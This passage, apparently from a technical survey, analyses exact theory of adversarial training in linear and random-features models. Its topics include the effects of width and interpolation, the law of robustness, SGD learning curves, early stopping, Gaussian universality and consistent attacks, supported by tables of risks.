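The formulas for M and S suggest a reason for the harm. A network can fit the training labels either by learning the linear rule or by using the remainders uⱼ, which differ from one training input to the next, to memorize each label separately. Learning the linear rule requires b to be close to θ₀, which gives a sensitivity of about 1 at any width. If the network is very wide, memorizing n labels of variance 1 takes weights with a squared length of about n/(0.091N), which gives a sensitivity of about 1.7√(n/N). This becomes arbitrarily small as N grows, so adversarial training comes to favour memorization. Memorization doesn't help on fresh inputs, because their remainders are new.

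The next table shows the effect at n/d = 3 without label noise. Its values come from applying the standard theory of minimum-norm interpolation to the equivalent Gaussian features. Ordinary training selects the interpolator with the smallest ‖θ‖, while adversarial training with a budget close to zero selects the one with the smallest S.

| N/n | Standard risk, ordinary training | Standard risk, budget near zero | Sensitivity S, budget near zero |
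| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.96 | 0.16 |

The third column is lowest near N/n = 2, which agrees with the finite optimum that Hassani and Javanmard report. At N/n = 100, the adversarially trained network fits every training label, and an attack of size 0.5 moves its predictions by only 0.08. But the network predicts fresh responses hardly better than the zero model. For any fixed positive budget, the trained network approaches the zero model as N/n goes to infinity, because its sensitivity cannot exceed that of a network that only memorizes.

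Ordinary training avoids this because it penalizes ‖θ‖ instead of S. Many features can jointly represent the linear rule, so the required ‖θ‖² falls in proportion to 1/N, as it does for memorization. The balance between fitting the rule and memorizing therefore stays the same, and the network approaches ridge regression on the original inputs. At infinite width and a test budget of 0.5, its robust risk is 0.33, close to the true rule's 0.25, whereas training with any positive budget gives a robust risk of 1. Hassani and Javanmard use a training budget close to zero to represent ordinary training, which changes the results little near N = n but substantially for wide networks.

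In this model, then, greater width harms robustness when adversarial training is the only regularizer. Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, measured the robustness of random features classifiers trained on image data without an adversary. Adding features consistently made the classifiers more robust, except when the Laplacian kernel was trained with squared loss. Their task was classification, so the results are only loosely comparable, but they fit the ordinary-training column better than the adversarial one.

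The sensitivities also suggest why the peak moves right, which Hassani and Javanmard do not explain. As in adversarially trained linear regression, a model trained under a larger budget probably interpolates only at a greater width, where a less sensitive interpolator exists. At N/n = 1.2, even the least sensitive interpolator has a sensitivity of 1.5.

### Interpolation is harmful even without label noise

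Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021) showed in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* that label noise is not the only reason to avoid interpolation. They used linear models with isotropic Gaussian inputs and exact labels, and restricted the test adversary to perturbations orthogonal to the true parameter θ₀, which therefore has a robust risk of zero.

For regression, they compared the minimum-norm interpolator with ridge regression, both trained without an adversary. The table below shows the risks given by their exact formula for a test budget of 0.4 and θ₀ of length 1. Each cell gives the standard risk, then the robust risk. The ridge penalty is chosen to minimize the robust risk.

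| d/n | Interpolator | Ridge regression |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.50 / 0.77 | 0.52 / 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.75 / 1.02 | 0.82 / 0.96 |
| 8 | 0.88 / 1.09 | 0.97 / 1.00 |

With exact labels, the interpolator is the projection of θ₀ onto the space spanned by the training inputs. This projection is shorter than θ₀ and has a component orthogonal to it. Standard risk weights the error along θ₀ and the orthogonal error equally, but the adversary exploits only the orthogonal error. At d/n = 4, the ridge penalty raises the squared error along θ₀ from 0.56 to 0.77 and reduces the squared orthogonal error from 0.19 to 0.05. This lowers the robust risk but raises the standard risk.

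At high overparametrization, regularization helps mostly by shrinking the estimate toward zero. The zero model has a robust risk of 1, and at d/n = 8 the best ridge estimate is barely better. Beyond d/n = π/(2ε²), about 9.8 in this example, the best ridge estimate is the zero model. The result shows that interpolation can be harmful without noise, but regularization does not make such highly overparametrized models useful.

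For classification, Donhauser and colleagues trained logistic regression with a ridge penalty against ℓ∞ attacks, using a true parameter with a single nonzero coordinate. When the data are robustly separable, the classifier approaches the one with the largest robust margin as the penalty goes to zero. In simulations with 1,000 samples and 8,000 dimensions, this classifier had higher standard and robust errors than one trained with a larger penalty. Stopping gradient descent early had a similar benefit to increasing the penalty.

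A perturbation of 0.1 moves about 8% of the inputs across the true boundary, so ordinary adversarial training might itself have introduced noise here. Donhauser and colleagues therefore repeated the training with perturbations that cannot cross the boundary. The robust error was about the same, and regularization still helped. They also derived the limiting errors with the CGMT, and these confirm the advantage of a positive penalty.

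The formulas do not explain this advantage, so the proposed mechanism for classification is a conjecture supported by simulations. With a strong penalty, the logistic loss is nearly linear, so training maximizes the average margin minus a multiple of the ℓ1 norm and favours sparse weights. With a vanishing penalty, training maximizes the smallest margin. In high dimensions the inputs are almost orthogonal, so raising every margin requires many nonzero weights, which an ℓ∞ adversary can exploit. The argument assumes that the true parameter is sparse, and the advantage might be smaller if it is dense.

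In one experiment, they flipped the labels of some training points. With enough flipped labels, no classifier could separate the data robustly any more, and the robust error of the unpenalized classifier fell. A well-chosen ridge penalty still worked better, so they do not recommend adding label noise.

### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion about size. They measure robustness by the Lipschitz constant, the largest change in a model's output per unit change in its input. Their law states that any model with p parameters that fits noisy data too closely must have a Lipschitz constant of at least order

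√(nd/p),

up to logarithmic factors. Solving n equations generally takes about n parameters, but fitting the data with a bounded Lipschitz constant takes about nd.

The law has three main conditions. First, the labels must contain noise, and the model's training error must be below the noise level by a fixed amount. Second, the model must depend smoothly on its parameters, whose size may grow only polynomially with n and d. Third, the inputs must satisfy isoperimetry, meaning that every function with a small Lipschitz constant is nearly constant over most of the distribution. High-dimensional Gaussians and uniform distributions on spheres have this property.

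The proof starts with a fixed function with Lipschitz constant L and labels that are random signs. By isoperimetry, the function takes at least one of the values 1 and −1 with probability below about exp(−d/L²), so the chance that it matches all n labels is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A model class with p bounded parameters behaves roughly like a collection of exp(p) functions. For one of them to match all n labels, p must be at least of order nd/L², which is the law.

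The bound is essentially the best possible. In high dimensions, random inputs are far apart, so a sum of smooth bumps, one centred at each training input, can reproduce the labels with a bounded Lipschitz constant. Storing the n centres and n labels takes n(d + 1) numbers.

Bubeck and Sellke also apply the law to ImageNet, a set of about 14 million photographs. They estimate that a robust model would need at least 10 to 100 billion parameters, more than robustly trained networks had at the time. They call this kind of extrapolation highly speculative, because it requires guesses about the effective dimension of images and about what counts as noise.

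Later work relaxes some of the conditions. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) addresses unbounded weights, a case Bubeck and Sellke left open. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) includes extensions to models with several outputs and to data from a Markov chain. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) argues that stable classifiers need overparametrization too.

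The isoperimetry assumption is harder to drop. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) does without it, but its general lower bound on the Lipschitz constant is only of order n^(1/d). For 3,000 samples in 1,000 dimensions, n^(1/d) is 1.008, so in the proportional limit this bound places almost no constraint on model size.

### Whether the results conflict

Hassani and Javanmard reply that a robust model need not interpolate. It can trade larger errors on the training points for smaller errors around them, and a model with few parameters can do this with a small Lipschitz constant. In their own data, for example, the true linear rule has d parameters and a Lipschitz constant of 1. The law does not apply to this rule because its training error is at the noise level. Bubeck and Sellke similarly note that one could avoid the law by stopping training once the error reaches the noise level.

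The two papers also scale the inputs differently, to length about 1 in Bubeck and Sellke and about √d in Hassani and Javanmard. Converting to the latter scale divides the Lipschitz constant by √d, so the law's minimum for a random features model becomes about √(n/N), which is bounded once N is of order n.

Wide random features networks that memorize the labels have a sensitivity of about 1.7√(n/N) at typical inputs, which is roughly the lowest the law allows. But they are robust only in the sense that their outputs change little under attack. At N/n = 100 in the earlier table, the network has low sensitivity but a standard risk of 0.96.

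So the theorems do not contradict each other. The law gives the number of parameters a smooth interpolator needs, and the random features result shows that a smooth interpolator can still predict badly. When Bubeck and Sellke apply the law to experiments, they assume that a small robust test error should go with a small training error and a small Lipschitz constant. This assumption does not carry over to linear regression with noise, where the rule with the lowest robust risk does not fit the training data below the noise level. Whether good image classifiers have to fit below the noise level is an empirical question. Bubeck and Sellke describe the relation between their law and robust test error as an open problem.

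*Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) includes a bound for a model with Lipschitz constant L that fits noisy training data exactly. At a budget ε, the model's robust test risk exceeds its robust training risk by at least σ² − (Lε)². A smoother interpolator therefore has a larger guaranteed gap, because its robust training risk is small while its test risk cannot fall below the noise level σ². The bound describes how misleading the training error is, but it does not determine how many parameters give the lowest robust test risk.

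Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, prove that interpolating noisy data harms adversarial robustness whatever the estimator. An adversary can move a test input onto a nearby training input, where an interpolator must return the noisy label. More data puts more training inputs within reach, so it can make interpolators less robust. However, their theorem assumes a fixed input dimension. In the model of Hassani and Javanmard, two inputs in dimension d are typically √(2d) apart, or about 14 when d = 100. Every perturbation budget they consider is far smaller than that distance, so the harm in their model must come from what the network learns between the training points.

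### Other attacks and trained first layers

The effect of width also depends on what the adversary can perturb. Vilucchio and colleagues study classification with d hidden variables that determine the label and p noisy features that the learner observes. The test adversary perturbs the hidden variables without changing the true score, and the training adversary perturbs the features. If p exceeds d, some features contain only noise, and the test adversary cannot affect them. Putting weight on these features makes predictions noisier but lowers the share of inputs whose predicted label the adversary can flip. Using exact equations, they show that overparametrization can raise or lower vulnerability, depending on the error measure and the regime, and that a trend over moderate widths can reverse at extreme ones.

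All these models fix the features before training, whereas a real network learns them. Recent exact work on ordinary training has begun to account for feature learning. *Asymptotic Analysis of Two-Layer Neural Networks after One Gradient Step* (2025) studies networks whose first layer is trained for one gradient step, and *Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks* (2026) compares one step with two. Comparable formulas for an adversarially trained first layer appear to be missing. Adversarial training could turn the features towards θ₀, which might make it easier to learn the linear rule than to memorize, or it could lead to even less sensitive ways of memorizing. The fixed-feature theory cannot be used to predict which would happen.

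## Exact learning curves under stochastic gradient descent

Most of the exact formulas so far describe the parameter that minimizes the training objective. Engineers rarely train until they reach this minimizer, and they often stop early because a network's robust test error can rise late in training. For ℓ2 attacks on linear models, the errors during training can also be calculated exactly if every step uses a new sample.

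### One new sample per step

Streaming stochastic gradient descent (SGD) draws a fresh sample at each step, updates the parameter and never uses that sample again. *Hitting the High-Dimensional Notes* (2023) gives online SGD and one-pass SGD as other names for it. With an adversary and squared loss, a step first computes the residual e = y − x·θ, then moves the input to its worst position,

x′ = x − ε sign(e) θ/‖θ‖,

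and finally changes θ by (η/d)(y − x′·θ)x′. The learning rate is η. Dividing by d keeps the steps stable, because a standard Gaussian input has squared length close to d. Without an attack, a step with η = 1 removes almost the whole residual on the current sample.

Let t be the number of steps divided by d. Each step uses one sample, so t is also the sample ratio δ of the data used so far.

Sabelli (2026) proved in *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* that in high dimensions the risks follow a fixed curve in t, which solves a system of differential equations. The inputs come from two Gaussian classes, each with its own mean and covariance, and the covariances must share the same principal directions. The response is either the class label or a function of x·θ₀ and noise. Least squares and logistic regression fit this model.

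For each principal direction, the equations track the square of θ's coefficient and the products of that coefficient with those of θ₀ and the class means. These quantities determine the length of θ, both risks and the distance to the most robust parameter. Over any fixed time span, the gap between an actual run and the predicted curve shrinks almost as fast as 1/√d, and the probability that this bound fails falls faster than any power of 1/d. The theorem applies until θ becomes too long or reaches a point where the loss is not differentiable, such as θ = 0, so training has to start elsewhere. In simulations of least squares and logistic regression, the spread of 30 runs around the predicted curve narrowed as d grew.

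### An adaptive learning rate and penalty

For least squares with a single class centred at zero, the gradient shows how the adversary changes training. Half the robust risk is

s²/2 + √(2/π) ε s‖θ‖ + ε²‖θ‖²/2,

where s² is the standard risk. The gradient of s²/2 is Σ(θ − θ₀). By the product rule, the middle term contributes a multiple of this gradient and a multiple of θ. With q = ‖θ‖/s, the total is

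a [Σ(θ − θ₀) + λθ],

where a = 1 + √(2/π) εq and λ = (ε² + √(2/π) ε/q)/a.

The bracket is the gradient of ridge regression with penalty λ. So on average, adversarial training takes ridge regression steps with learning rate ηa. Both a and λ change with q, the ratio of the parameter's length to the square root of the standard risk. Sabelli identifies q as the quantity that governs training.

When the model is inaccurate or its parameter has a small norm, q is small and the penalty is large. As the model becomes accurate, the penalty shrinks and the learning rate rises. At ε = 0.5, λ is 4.1 and a is 1.04 for q = 0.1, while λ is 0.11 and a is 3.0 for q = 5. The pull towards zero stays at least √(2/π) εs even when the norm of θ is small, whereas the pull of a fixed ridge penalty vanishes with θ. A large budget can therefore make the zero model optimal, which no finite ridge penalty does.

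When Σ is the identity and θ₀ has length 1, the system reduces to two equations. Let m = θ·θ₀ and Q = ‖θ‖², and write r for the robust risk. Then

dm/dt = ηa [1 − (1 + λ)m]

dQ/dt = 2ηa [m − (1 + λ)Q] + η²r.

The last term comes from the randomness of the samples. The random parts of the steps nearly cancel along any single direction, but the small amounts left over in all d directions together make θ longer.

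This randomness is the only difference between adversarial training and ordinary SGD with learning rate ηa and penalty λ. In ordinary SGD, the last term is η²a²s², which is smaller by η²(1 − 2/π)ε²‖θ‖². At the most robust parameter in the running example (σ = 1, ε = 0.5), the difference is 1.4% of the term. Sabelli proved that the standard risks and squared lengths of the two methods differ by at most a constant times ε², as long as both quantities stay bounded and away from zero. The constant doesn't depend on d but may grow with training time.

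### Where a constant learning rate leads

The next table gives the limits of the two equations in the running example. Each cell contains the standard risk and then the robust risk at ε = 0.5.

| Learning rate η | Ordinary SGD | Adversarial SGD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.33 / 2.73 | 1.44 / 2.36 |
| 0.1 | 1.05 / 2.16 | 1.25 / 1.85 |
| Approaching zero | 1.00 / 2.05 | 1.23 / 1.76 |

A high learning rate can cancel the benefit of adversarial training. At η = 0.5, the limiting robust risk is above 2, the risk of the zero model. SGD nearly reaches this limit after ten samples per dimension. Fully minimizing the adversarial objective on the same number of samples gives 1.25 / 1.84, so most of the excess comes from the learning rate, not a shortage of data. A lower rate reduces the excess but needs more samples.

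For a general covariance, Sabelli finds that if q converges, the average coefficients converge to those of the ridge solution

(Σ + λI)⁻¹Σθ₀,

with λ evaluated at the limiting q. The proof shows that q stays bounded, but only simulations support its convergence. As η goes to zero, the limit becomes the most robust parameter, which also has ridge form.

Sabelli's claim that SGD itself converges to the ridge solution holds only for each direction separately. The random error in any one direction vanishes as d grows, but the combined error across all d directions does not. At η = 0.5 in the example, the average parameter is 0.60θ₀, with squared length 0.36, while the actual parameter has squared length 0.64.

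### Choosing the learning rate

In ordinary least squares without label noise, a suitable constant learning rate brings the parameter steadily closer to θ₀. Sabelli shows that no constant rate guarantees a steady approach to the most robust parameter θ* under attack. Write ∇ for the gradient above and v̄ for the average feature variance. In the limiting equations, the squared distance to θ* changes at the rate

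−2η (θ − θ*)·∇ + η² v̄ r.

The first term is the progress, and the second is the cost of random steps. The Polyak step is the learning rate that makes this distance fall fastest,

η = (θ − θ*)·∇ / (v̄r),

and any rate above twice this value increases the distance. Without an attack or label noise, the numerator and r both equal s², so the Polyak step is always 1/v̄. Under attack, the numerator goes to zero as θ approaches θ*, but r stays positive because the adversary causes errors even there. The largest safe rate therefore falls to zero. Label noise has the same effect in ordinary training.

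Adversarial training can leave SGD at a higher robust risk even when the adversary doesn't change the optimum. In the isotropic example without label noise and at ε = 0.5, the true parameter θ₀ minimizes both risks and has a robust risk of 0.25. With η = 0.5, ordinary SGD converges to θ₀, but adversarial SGD settles at a robust risk of 0.41.

Exact line search instead picks the learning rate that lowers the robust risk most at the next step. It often takes smaller steps than the Polyak rule. Collins-Woodfin, Seroussi and colleagues (2024) proved in *The High Line* that exact line search can converge arbitrarily more slowly than SGD with the best constant rate in ordinary least squares with very unequal feature variances.

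Sabelli writes the ratio of the line-search step to the Polyak step as a product of two factors. If the average variance is 1, the first factor is

(u + λ)/(w + λ),

where w is the average squared variance and u is the average variance of the directions in which the model still has excess ridge risk, weighted by that excess. In one of Sabelli's test covariances, w is 5.25 and the smallest variance is about 0.33. If all the remaining excess lies in the lowest-variance directions, the factor is 0.06 at λ = 0 and 0.21 at λ = 1. The adversary's penalty therefore reduces the problem that unequal variances cause.

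The second factor reflects a mismatch in ridge penalties. Line search measures progress on the ridge problem with the current λ, while the Polyak step accounts for the penalty at θ*. The two steps can therefore differ even when all variances are equal.

In simulations with 800 dimensions, the two rules performed similarly when the variances were nearly equal and differed more when they were unequal. Sabelli's formula compares the steps at the same parameter, so it does not determine how much slower a whole run would be. Neither rule is practical as it stands, because both require knowing the data distribution and the Polyak step also requires θ*.

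### When early stopping is enough

A model can also become robust without an adversary in training if one stops at the right time. Dohmatob and Scetbon studied this in their 2023 paper for gradient descent on the standard risk with unlimited data. Starting from zero with very small steps, the parameter at time t is

θ = (I − e^(−tΣ))θ₀,

where t is now the learning rate times the number of steps. Training multiplies the coefficient along a direction of variance v by 1 − e^(−tv), so high-variance directions grow first. Ridge regression with λ = 1/t has a similar effect, with the multiplier tv/(1 + tv).

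With identity covariance, every coefficient grows at the same rate, so the path passes through all shrunken copies of θ₀. One of these copies is the most robust parameter for an ℓ2 attack, so early stopping is exactly optimal. In the running example, the best stopping time is t = 0.73, although the standard risk keeps falling after that.

For other covariances, early stopping gives a robust risk within a factor of 1.69 of the lowest possible under ℓ2 attacks. (Dohmatob and Scetbon measure errors against the noiseless response here.) This is because at λ = 1/t, gradient descent leaves no more error in any direction than ridge does, and its coefficients are at most 1.30 times as large, so both parts of the robust risk are at most 1.30² = 1.69 times those of the ridge solution. Choosing the best t requires knowing the robust risk. Training to the end gives θ₀, which can be far from robust.

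Early stopping can fail when the attack is stronger on some features than on others. Dohmatob and Scetbon give an example with two features of variance 1 and θ₀ = (0.1, 1). Suppose an adversary with a budget of 1 can move the first feature by up to 10 or the second by up to 0.1, or combine smaller moves. Gradient descent shrinks both coefficients equally because the features have the same variance, even though the first is far more exposed to the attack. Its robust risk therefore never falls below 0.91, whereas dropping the first coefficient and keeping the second gives a robust risk of 0.036.

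They fix this by rescaling the features before training so that exposed features learn more slowly. In this example, the multipliers become 1 − e^(−t/100) and 1 − e^(−100t). At t = 0.1, the second coefficient is almost fully trained while the first is still near zero. For any such ellipsoidal attack, a suitable rescaling restores the factor of 1.69.

Under ℓ∞ attacks with identity covariance, early stopping is near-optimal if the coefficients of θ₀ have similar magnitudes, but it can be arbitrarily bad if a few are large and many are small. In the earlier example with a million coefficients 1/k, early stopping gives practically no improvement on the robust risk of θ₀, because it cannot remove the small coefficients without also shrinking the large ones.

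If the features are uncorrelated, some rescaling brings the robust risk within 11% of the minimum for any ℓp attack, but finding that rescaling may be hard. Dohmatob and Scetbon therefore propose first estimating θ₀ and Σ, then minimizing (s + ε‖θ‖∗)², where s is computed without label noise. The resulting robust risk is within 11% of the minimum for every attack norm, plus an error from the estimates.

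### Repeated passes over a fixed sample

In streaming SGD, θ does not depend on the next sample, so each step is, in expectation, a gradient step on the true robust risk. With repeated passes, SGD instead descends the training objective and approaches its minimizer after long training. Because streaming SGD never revisits a sample, the streaming theory cannot describe a model that memorizes its training set.

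When the sample is fixed, early stopping also limits how much noise the model fits. *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (2026) studies very wide networks in a regime where training behaves like kernel regression. With early stopping, these networks achieve the best possible worst-case rate of convergence for robust risk. If training continues until the network fits every response, the robust risk can grow without limit as the sample grows, even in a case where the standard risk converges to its optimum. Simulations by Peng and Yang suggest that training may have to stop considerably earlier for robustness than for standard risk, so standard validation error could be a poor basis for choosing the stopping time.

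Stopping time also matters for classifiers on separable data, where training to convergence with an ℓ2 budget gives the same direction as ordinary training. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (2025) shows that, without an adversary, gradient descent stopped at an ideal time approaches the lowest possible classification error as the sample grows, if the logistic model is correct. Before convergence, an ℓ2 budget can change the classifier's direction because it changes how much weight each training point gets.

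Sabelli cites exact learning curves for ordinary small-batch SGD with repeated passes over the data, but the equations for adversarial training cover only a single pass.

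## Simulations, real data and the limits of the assumptions

In simulations, the exact formulas are already accurate in a few hundred dimensions. There is much less evidence on how well they describe data that are not Gaussian, or labels that do not follow a linear rule.

### How close simulations come to the limit

The main papers all compare their formulas with models trained on simulated data:

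| Setting | Source | Size of the simulation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regression, ℓ2 attacks | Javanmard and colleagues | 1,000 dimensions |
| Random features regression | Hassani and Javanmard | 100 dimensions, 300 samples |
| Gaussian mixture, ℓ2, ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks | Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi | 400 dimensions, 100 runs per point |
| Classification, ℓ∞ attacks | Taheri and colleagues | 200 dimensions, 20 runs |
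| Block features | Tanner and colleagues | 1,000 dimensions, 20 runs |
| Attacks that preserve the true score | Vilucchio and colleagues | 500 dimensions, 10 runs |

All of them report close agreement, and Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi call theirs "a near perfect match".

Least squares gives a rough idea of how far the risk can be from its limit at these sizes. At a sample ratio of 2 with σ = 1, the limiting standard risk is 2. In 100 dimensions, the average over many training sets is 2.01, but the risk from a single training set typically differs from that average by about 0.2. In 1,000 dimensions, the typical difference is about 0.06. This is why most of the simulations average many runs.

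The simulations are useful because the proofs guarantee little for problems of moderate size. For random features, Hassani and Javanmard prove that their formula for the worst perturbation holds for all but a fraction of inputs of order 1/(log d)². This bound falls by only a little more than half as the dimension d rises from 100 to 1,000. In classification, Vilucchio and colleagues bound the probability that a summary of the trained classifier differs from its limit by more than t. The bound falls exponentially in nt⁴, but with n = 1,000 samples and t = 0.1, nt⁴ is only 0.1.

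Tanner and colleagues also checked whether training needs the exact worst perturbation. They derived a second set of formulas for the fast gradient method, which takes one step based on the gradient and requires less computation for deep networks. With a defence matrix M, this step lowers each margin by an amount proportional to θ·Mθ/‖θ‖₂ instead of √(θ·Mθ). The learning curves looked much the same, although the differences between the defences were larger.

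In these comparisons, the simulated data come from the distribution that the theorem assumes. Agreement between simulation and theory therefore supports the derivation and the numerical solution of the equations, and shows that finite-size errors are small. It is not evidence that real data resemble the model.

### When non-Gaussian inputs give the same errors

Many non-Gaussian input distributions lead to the same limiting errors as Gaussian inputs with the same mean and covariance, a property called Gaussian universality. The central limit theorem partly explains this, since a prediction x·θ adds up many small contributions and can be close to Gaussian even if the individual coordinates are not. However, the theorem alone does not prove universality, because the trained θ depends on the training inputs.

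Several proofs deal with this dependence for ordinary training. Vilucchio and colleagues cite Montanari and Saeed (2022) on empirical risk minimization, Hu and Lu (2023) on random features, and Dandi and colleagues (2023) on mixtures, among others. A theorist can use these results to replace suitable features with Gaussian ones of the same covariance.

Universality can fail if a few weights dominate the prediction. Suppose every input coordinate is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the adversary has an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. If the true rule uses only one coordinate, every input is at distance 1 from the boundary, so the rule's robust error is zero, whereas the Gaussian formula gives 38%. If the rule weights 1,000 coordinates equally, its robust error is about 36%, and this approaches 38% as the number of coordinates grows.

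The Gaussian model's predictions can also fail if all coordinates of an input share a scale that varies randomly between inputs, as pixel values do when images differ in contrast. Suppose the coordinates have standard deviation 0.5 in half of the inputs and 1.32 in the other half. Over all inputs, each coordinate has variance 1 and the coordinates are uncorrelated, as in the Gaussian model. But 49% of inputs lie within 0.5 of the true boundary, compared with 38% in the Gaussian model, and adding dimensions does not change this.

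Hassani and Javanmard prove a Gaussian equivalence for adversarial training with nonlinear random features under ℓ2 attacks, but the inputs to those features still have to be Gaussian. For other inputs, Taheri and colleagues rely on simulations, which suggest that their results extend to sub-Gaussian distributions (those with tails no heavier than a Gaussian's).

For classification, a proof that covers non-Gaussian inputs seems plausible. Once the dual norm of θ is fixed, adversarial training is ordinary training with a shifted loss and an extra penalty, so a universality theorem that allows this loss and penalty should apply. In 2026, Vilucchio and colleagues still listed the assumption of Gaussian inputs as a limitation, although they expect their results to hold more broadly.

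An ℓ∞ attack makes universality harder to establish because it depends on the coordinate system. Rotating the inputs onto their principal components leaves the problem unchanged under an ℓ2 attack but changes an ℓ∞ attack, so the errors under ℓ∞ also depend on how the principal components and θ₀ are oriented relative to the original coordinates. ℓ∞ training also favours classifiers with a few large weights, for which the central limit theorem is least reliable.

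### Linear classifiers on images

Tanner and colleagues tested their ideas about robust and non-robust features on two image tasks. On CIFAR-10, a linear classifier had to distinguish cars from trucks using the first 2,500 principal components. On Fashion-MNIST, it had to separate odd-numbered from even-numbered clothing classes using the first 500. Principal components are uncorrelated and have decreasing variances, so they resemble the power-law version of the Block Feature Model.

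They first trained a classifier without an adversary and measured how much each component contributed to the correct label under attack. They called components above a cutoff robust and the others non-robust, and then restricted the attack to one group at a time. The errors, in percent, were:

| Components under attack | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 22.25 | 3.96 |
| Robust | 22.30 | 4.27 |
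| Non-robust | 26.45 | 5.95 |
| All | 26.45 | 6.35 |

Almost all of the damage came through the non-robust components. This partly follows from the cutoff, which Tanner and colleagues set by hand so that these components would explain most of the boundary error. The result still shows that such a split is possible on real images.

They then trained the classifier adversarially with three defence matrices. The uniform defence protected all components equally, while the other two protected each component in proportion to its variance or to the inverse of its variance. Tanner and colleagues concluded that uniform and inverse protection worked well compared with proportional protection. The standard errors were:

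| Protection | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform | 19.50 | 3.95 |
| Proportional to variance | 22.10 | 3.91 |
| Inverse to variance | 19.65 | 3.92 |

On CIFAR-10, proportional protection changed the standard error by only 0.15 percentage points compared with training without an adversary. This fits the linear theory, in which such protection does not change the classifier's direction if data are unlimited.

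The theory also predicts that protecting low-variance features raises the standard error when data are plentiful. On CIFAR-10, uniform and inverse protection instead lowered it by almost three points. The sample size could explain this. The two classes have 10,000 training images, or four per component, and the undefended classifier misclassified 7.5% of training images but 22% of test images. Shrinking low-variance components probably removed more noise than signal.

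Fashion-MNIST has 120 training images per component, and the three standard errors differ by about four test images out of 10,000. These experiments therefore support uniform protection as a reasonable default but do not test the predicted loss of accuracy with plentiful data.

### Perturbations that change the true label

The usual robust error counts a changed prediction as wrong even if the perturbation moved the input across the true boundary. For photographs, this is reasonable if the perturbation is too small to change what a person sees, but in the linear models some allowed perturbations move the input across the boundary.

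Vilucchio and colleagues use the term "consistent attacks" for the score-preserving attacks described earlier, which change the prediction but not the true score x·θ₀. The error under label-preserving attacks is at least the error under consistent attacks and at most the usual robust error.

For Gaussian inputs with covariance Σ, the share of inputs on which a consistent attack exists is

2Φ(εD/√(θ·Σθ)) − 1,

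where D is the distance from θ to the nearest multiple of θ₀, measured in the dual norm. Without label noise, the consistent robust error at budget ε equals the usual robust error at the smaller budget ρε, with ρ = D/‖θ‖∗. It is also at least ρ times the usual robust error at the full budget.

For isotropic inputs and ℓ2 attacks, ρ is √(1 − c²), as before. The next table adds the consistent robust error to the earlier errors for a budget of 0.5, in percent:

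| Alignment c | Standard error | Usual robust error | Consistent robust error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50.0 | 69.1 | 69.1 |
| 0.8 | 20.5 | 44.4 | 34.1 |
| 0.95 | 10.1 | 38.9 | 17.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 38.3 | 0 |

The usual robust error hardly falls once c is above 0.95, although the classifier is still improving. The remaining error comes almost entirely from inputs near the true boundary. Consistent attacks instead reveal the part of the classifier that differs from the true rule, so they become harmless as the classifier learns that rule.

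In high dimensions, an adversary can exploit even a small difference between the classifier and the truth. With c = 0.95 and a perturbation a tenth as long as a typical input, a consistent attack exists for about 25% of inputs in 100 dimensions and 99.8% in 10,000 dimensions. The classifier has a standard error of 10.1% in both cases.

The covariance also affects how easily an attacker can exploit estimation errors. If the true rule depends only on the highest-variance direction, errors in low-variance directions are easier to exploit than errors of the same length in other high-variance directions.

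More data reduces consistent attacks by improving the estimator's alignment with the true weights. In the calculations of Vilucchio and colleagues, the consistent robust error fell faster with the sample ratio than the usual robust error. If the true weights come from a continuous distribution, the consistent robust error cannot reach zero at a finite ratio, because even the best possible estimator is not perfectly aligned. For some discrete or sparse distributions, the weights can be recovered exactly above a critical sample ratio.

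In the isotropic ℓ2 case, this error and the standard error both depend on training only through c, and both fall as c rises. Adversarial training therefore reduces this error only if it also reduces the standard error, so accuracy and robustness do not conflict. The published curves do not isolate the effect of adversarial training, because most use either no adversary or a training budget tuned together with the ridge penalty.

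### Overparametrization and consistent attacks

Vilucchio and colleagues study overparametrization in the hidden-variable model described earlier. When the number p of observed features exceeds the number d of hidden variables, d of the features are noisy copies of the hidden variables and the rest are pure noise. Each hidden variable has variance 1/d and the noise in each feature has variance 1/p. Adding features therefore adds pure noise but also makes the copies less noisy.

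The effect is visible in a simple classifier whose weight vector is the average of yᵢxᵢ over n = d training points. The adversary moves the hidden variables by up to 0.5 standard deviations. The consistent boundary error is the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly until a consistent attack changes the predicted label.

| Number of features | Standard error | Consistent boundary error | Consistent robust error |
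| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| d | 38.7 | 12.6 | 51.3 |
| 10d | 30.9 | 15.9 | 46.8 |
| Unlimited | 28.6 | 17.1 | 45.6 |

With more features, the classifier gets more clean inputs right, so the adversary has more correct answers to attack. The predictions also depend less on noise and more on the hidden variables, which are the only part the adversary can move. Both effects raise the boundary error, but the standard error falls by more.

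Vilucchio and colleagues found the same pattern for adversarial training with a tuned budget and penalty. Over the range they plotted, the consistent robust error fell as p/n grew, while the usual robust error and the consistent boundary error stayed roughly constant or rose slightly. Simulations in 500 dimensions matched these results. The benefit depends on the assumption that adding features makes the informative ones cleaner, which may not hold when one widens a real model.

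They also report that the trends in the two consistent errors reverse at extreme widths, but this result is doubtful. It relies on the alignment falling to zero as p grows, which would raise the standard error to 50%. In their model, however, the copies become almost noise-free, and the pure-noise features only help fit individual labels, which is equivalent to using a smoother loss. Training therefore reduces to ordinary penalized training on the hidden variables, and its standard error stays below 50%. The published equation for the alignment appears to be missing a factor of √(p/d).

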